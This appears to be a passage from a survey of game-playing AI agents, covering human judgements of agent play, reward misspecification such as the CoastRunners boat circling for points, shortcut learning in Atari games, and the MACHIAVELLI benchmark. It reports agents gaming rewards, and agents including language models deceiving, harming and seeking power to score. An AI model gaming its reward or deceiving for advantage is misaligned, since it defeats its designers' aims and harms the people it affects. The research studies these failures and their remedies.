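### A team game with three kinds of opponent

Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, collected both win rates and human judgements in an actual game. Two teams of two fight over a small zone, and a team wins by holding it for eight seconds in total. Fifteen people played against three kinds of agent:

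- a language model that twice a second gives each team member one of four trained skills, such as fighting or retreating
- a set of handwritten rules for choosing among the same four skills
- a single policy trained by reinforcement learning to do everything

At the end, participants chose the team that had felt most like competent human players.

| Agent | Games won against people | Chosen as most human-like | Kills per death, against other agents |
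|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model with trained skills | 25.6% | 60% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten rules | 13.3% | 6.7% | 0.41 |
| Single trained policy | 1.1% | 33.3% | 2.07 |

The language model ranked first on both measures, but the order of the other two agents was reversed. The single policy won one game in 90 against people, yet five participants found it the most human-like, while only one chose the handwritten rules. It kept its distance and shot well, which gave it the best ratio of kills to deaths, but it rarely entered the zone. One participant thought this style of play resembled how people play the shooting game Battlefield.

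With 15 participants, this is weak evidence. The votes differ significantly from an even three-way split (p = .027), but mostly because the language model got nine of them. The other two agents split the remaining six votes five to one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if people had no preference between them.

Participants in this experiment did not choose between an agent and a person. The winning language model averaged 2.8 on a separate five-point scale for human-likeness, below the neutral 3. Because the final question included the word "competent", participants may also have considered skill, so the votes aren't a pure measure of resemblance.

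### Which mistakes look human

The BotPrize winners suggest that judges reward imperfection, but the later studies show that judges can also take it as a sign of a machine. One of Luqman and colleagues' judges rejected a real person's recording because the hand overshot the target and corrected itself twice. Some of Hösch and colleagues' participants took random jumping for a human habit, but one gave "random jumps" as proof of an AI. Another dismissed the language model's team as "too bad to be human".

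Hesitation and error therefore help an agent pass as human only when they match what a judge expects of people. Those expectations can change as people see more of what AI can do, so an agent that fooled judges in 2012 might not fool judges now.

Judges may also pay more attention to how a player moves than to how it plans. Hingston describes an earlier experiment by Laird and Duchi, in which eight judges watched recordings of the shooting game Quake. They recognised 16 of 18 human players but 27 of 48 bots. A bot's reaction time and aim affected how human it seemed, but its aggressiveness and number of tactics did not. These results were noisy.

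Short videos make judging harder. Milani and colleagues' clips of the symbolic agent averaged 8.3 seconds, too short to show a strategy or whether the player learns from an opponent's actions. Their judges could replay a video but couldn't step into the character's path to see how it reacted. Judges who play in the game can do that, but Milani and colleagues cite earlier work in which some players neglected the game to concentrate on judging, and others did the reverse.

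### Passing as human without being a good partner

No judge in these studies had to cooperate with the agent. BotPrize players were all trying to kill each other, the runners and robot hands worked alone, and Hösch and colleagues' participants met the agents only as opponents. Behavior that convinces a judge that an agent is human can be a nuisance in a teammate. For example, a bot that abandons the objective to pursue a grudge may seem very human, but it leaves its teammates to defend the zone without it.

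Looking human may matter more for opponents. Hingston describes an experiment in which people played against ordinary scripted bots and bots trained on recorded human play. The players found the trained bots more human-like and more fun to play against.

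## High scores earned in ways people would not play

Judges who watch an agent for a few seconds may notice that it moves strangely, but they can't tell how it earns its points. Researchers describe three problems. The score may leave out something the designers wanted. The agent may depend on a cue that people don't use, and fail when that cue disappears. Or it may score well by doing things other players would object to. These problems need different remedies, since a better scoring rule won't necessarily help an agent that relies on the wrong cue.

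### The boat that never finished the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

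The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. Completing the course in the normal way can't earn that many points.

This is reward misspecification, which means that the reward an agent learns to maximise differs from what its designers want. Write *R* for the reward they used and *R*\* for the one that would express their aim. The mismatch matters if there are two policies for which

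$$J_R(\pi_1) < J_R(\pi_2) \quad\text{but}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi_1) > J_{R^*}(\pi_2)$$

In CoastRunners, π₁ finishes the race and π₂ circles in the lagoon. Training on *R* favours π₂.

The 20% figure probably comes from comparing an agent that pursued points with people who were trying to win a race. A player who cared only about points might have stayed in the lagoon too.

A better reward can fix such a problem once somebody has noticed it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) gives an example from the Atari game Kangaroo. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tended to stay there and got fairly high scores without completing the level. When the researchers added a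 reward based on the distance to the joey, their agent completed the level.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) shows a limit of this approach for an agent that can follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. If two rewards rank these policies differently and neither is constant, some change of policy will raise one reward and lower the other. Safe substitute rewards exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. The proof shows that a harmful policy exists, not that training will find one.

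Another approach is to keep the agent close to ordinary behaviour. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes the problem as a reward that is a good guide within a familiar range of behaviour but misleads an agent that leaves it. For example, hitting more targets in a boat race may well be a sign of better racing among people who are trying to finish, but not among boats circling in a lagoon. Laidlaw therefore trains agents to pursue the reward while staying near a reference policy, much as the Diplomacy researchers penalised departures from human play.

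OpenAI suggested similar remedies in 2016, including learning from human demonstrations and feedback. It thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The score matches the aim of the game well, but agents can still earn points in an unexpected way.

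Delfosse and colleagues discovered that an agent positioned its paddle mainly by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. They could see this because the agent chooses its actions with a decision tree that people can read, using a list of the objects on the screen and the distances between them. The strategy worked because the computer opponent constantly follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

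To check whether other agents did the same, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Ordinary neural-network agents that had been good at Pong then did about as badly as random players. A common diagnostic, which highlights the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choice, had not revealed this problem. It highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player.

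The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects the readable agent could use. After retraining, the agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

This shortcut could matter against a person. People don't always keep their paddle level with the ball, so an agent that copies the height of its opponent's paddle would often be in the wrong place. The experiments didn't include human opponents, but in one version of the game the opponent stood still after returning the ball, as a person might.

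### Making the games easier

Researchers can look for such dependence by training an agent on the original game and testing it on an altered one. If the altered game is harder, a lower score is difficult to interpret, because people might do worse too. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) introduced *HackAtari*, a tool that changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. It can recolour objects, stop them moving or remove them. The first version offered 50 variations of 16 games. The researchers reported human scores for nine of the variations, each averaged over at least three people.

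Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, focusing on changes that should not make a game harder for people. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The analysis covers 128 people across 15 games, with eight or nine people per game.

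The table gives average scores before and after the change for ten of the games. PPO and IMPALA are two common methods of reinforcement learning.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boxing: player's colour changed | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
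| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Bank Heist: constant pursuit, richer robberies | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
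| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. In a version where the cars are stopped, any player can walk the chicken straight across. People doubled their score in this version, but four of the six learning methods tested on it scored at or near 0.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games and did worse in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. PPO outscored them in 12 of the original games but in only two of the altered ones.

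The researchers measure each player's change relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(S_{\text{altered}}-R_{\text{altered}})-(S_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|S_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}$$

*S* is the player's score and *R* is the score of an agent that acts at random. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. PPO falls from 38.6 points above random play in the original game to 5.6 in the altered one, a change of −85%, while people rise from 5.4 to 8.4, a change of +55%. People were only about 3 points ahead of PPO there, a smaller gap than these percentages might suggest. PPO had lost its advantage and ended up at roughly the level of a beginner.

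Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts, which is well supported for Pong, where the decision tree revealed the cue. In Boxing and Breakout, the agents evidently depended on colour. Agents that received a list or map of objects instead of pixels handled colour changes much better, though they still struggled with most changes to the gameplay.

The failures in Freeway and Frostbite are harder to explain. An agent may have relied on a particular cue, or it may just never have seen stationary cars or ice. Gessler and colleagues had the same difficulty in Overcooked, where much of what looked like a clash of conventions came from unfamiliar situations.

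The agent's failure in Kangaroo probably has two causes, a missing cue and a misspecified reward. Removing the monkeys also removed the main source of points for an agent that had learned to punch them. Such an agent would fail whatever cues it used, because it had never learned to rescue the joey.

### Was the comparison fair?

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents directly on nine altered games. In seven of them, these agents reached at least 90% of the original agents' score in the original game. In Pong, for example, the original agent fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the game was altered, but an agent trained on the altered version reached 18.1. The method can learn these variants, so the failures came from what the original agents had learned. This answers a possible objection that the test is unfair to agents that never trained on the variants.

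The two exceptions were Kangaroo and Donkey Kong with their dangers removed, where even the retrained agents scored 0. An agent that explores at random may never reach the goal, which leaves it with no reward to learn from.

Retraining doesn't answer the objection for human partners, though. Every new partner creates situations the agent hasn't encountered, and people don't want to wait for another training run before starting a game.

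The study design also favored the human players. They always played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so part of their improvement may have come from experience with the game. Having half of them play the altered version first would have shown how much practice mattered. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered version, while the agents could not.

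The agents, though, had far more training. Most learned from 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second. Somebody who had played one version of Pong for that long might also have developed habits that fail when the opponent changes. The researchers deliberately avoided professional players, so the experiment can't test this.

In Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores fell by about a third in a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned a safe route that no longer worked, but they also mention fatigue as a possible cause.

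### Rearranging the chess pieces

Chess960, an established chess variant, could serve as an altered-game test. It shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves nearly all the other rules unchanged. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a neural network rated 2750, or grandmaster level. They report that its strength drops "closer to amateur level" on Chess960, but don't give a rating for it.

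The network chooses moves without trying out continuations. It may therefore have no way to make up for an unfamiliar position by calculating.

Lomasov and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise six human chess concepts from the network's internal activations. These concepts included control of the centre and a knight on a square from which pawns can't easily drive it away. The best classifier for the knight concept was right 83.6% of the time on ordinary positions and 72.4% on Chess960 positions. Across all six concepts and three kinds of classifier, accuracy was 1 to 12 percentage points lower on Chess960 positions.

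The researchers take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the classifiers had learned only from ordinary positions, so some of the drop may come from them rather than the network. The study also didn't test people, who can't rely on their opening knowledge in Chess960 either. The network's fall in playing strength is better evidence than the classifier results, but its size is hard to judge without a rating.

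### Points and harm in text adventures

An agent can also understand a game and win it by behaving badly. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, introduced in 2023, consists of 134 text adventures in which the player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Annotations on the scenes mark deception, theft, killing and other harms, as well as the power the player gains.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several agents on ten of the games. The table gives points as a percentage of those available. The other columns show the amount of harmful or power-seeking behaviour, where 100 is the amount for an agent that acts at random.

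| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking | Harm to others' well-being |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7% | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| LLaMA 2 | 12.8% | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| LLaMA 2, told to act ethically | 12.4% | 97 | 99 | 101 |

The agent trained to earn points scored highest and did the most harm. This can't be mainly because it got further into the story, since the agent with the penalty earned nearly as many points with far fewer violations. Progress may still explain part of the difference, because the benchmark adds up violations over the whole game and an agent that gets further has more opportunities to do harm.

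That agent uses a model to predict how harmful each action is. It then lowers the estimated value *Q* of any action whose predicted harm *f* exceeds a threshold γ:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(s,a) > \gamma\big]$$

Here *s* is the scene, *a* is the action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty lowered the agent's score by only 2 percentage points and removed about nine-tenths of the violations above the random level, so most of the harm was unnecessary for a high score.

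The remedy worked less well when the researchers applied it after training. They steered an agent already trained to earn points away from one kind of harm at a time, giving the harm model half the weight in each decision. Violations fell to about 100, but the agent earned only 15.6% of the points. An agent penalized during training has a chance to find other ways to earn points.

Reducing one kind of harm can also increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more, probably because deception is often available in the stories as a milder alternative to violence.

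The table has no row for human players, so it can't show that people would have behaved better. Many people enjoy playing a villain in a story, and no real person suffers when a fictional guard dies. The selfish agents in the Coins experiment are better evidence of behavior that players object to, because they took points from real people, who said it made them angry.

The results for language models are out of date. LLaMA 2, a small model from 2023, scored barely higher than random choice, so its low rate of violations may only mean that it played badly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average on six safety tests, including MACHIAVELLI, while Gemini 3 Pro came ninth. The newsletter gives only averages, and the other tests cover topics such as biology questions and overconfidence, so a model could rank well without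 doing well in the text adventures.

More recent models can gain from deception. In the conquest game that O'Neill and colleagues reported on in 2026, language models won more often when their instructions allowed it.

### People exploit games too

Human players also look for points in ways the designers didn't intend. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, often use programming errors to skip whole sections. An agent that did the same would be playing like some people, though not most. An unusual strategy is therefore weak evidence that an agent isn't human-like, unless researchers compare the agent with people who had the same goal and enough time to practise.

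People usually know when they are exploiting a game, and they can stop if a friend wants an ordinary race. The boat agent couldn't, because its reward did not distinguish racing from collecting points.

### How often it happens

A single case is enough to prove that an agent can score highly without playing as people do, but not to show how common this is. Researchers also tend to publish the cases that surprise them. OpenAI presented the boat as one example of how reinforcement learning can fail, not as a typical result.

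The Atari comparison covers more games, but Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them, so the share of failures is weak evidence about altered games in general. Over a broader set of 32 variants, every method still lost a significant part of its score on average, but the results varied widely. PPO's score in Breakout collapsed when the paddle and ball turned red, but rose slightly, from 391 to 413, when all the bricks turned red.

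The learning method also made a difference. IMPALA kept most of its score in the altered Pong, so training against the original opponent doesn't always make an agent as dependent on that opponent's paddle. To estimate how common such failures are, researchers would have to choose the games and changes before seeing how any agent performs on them.
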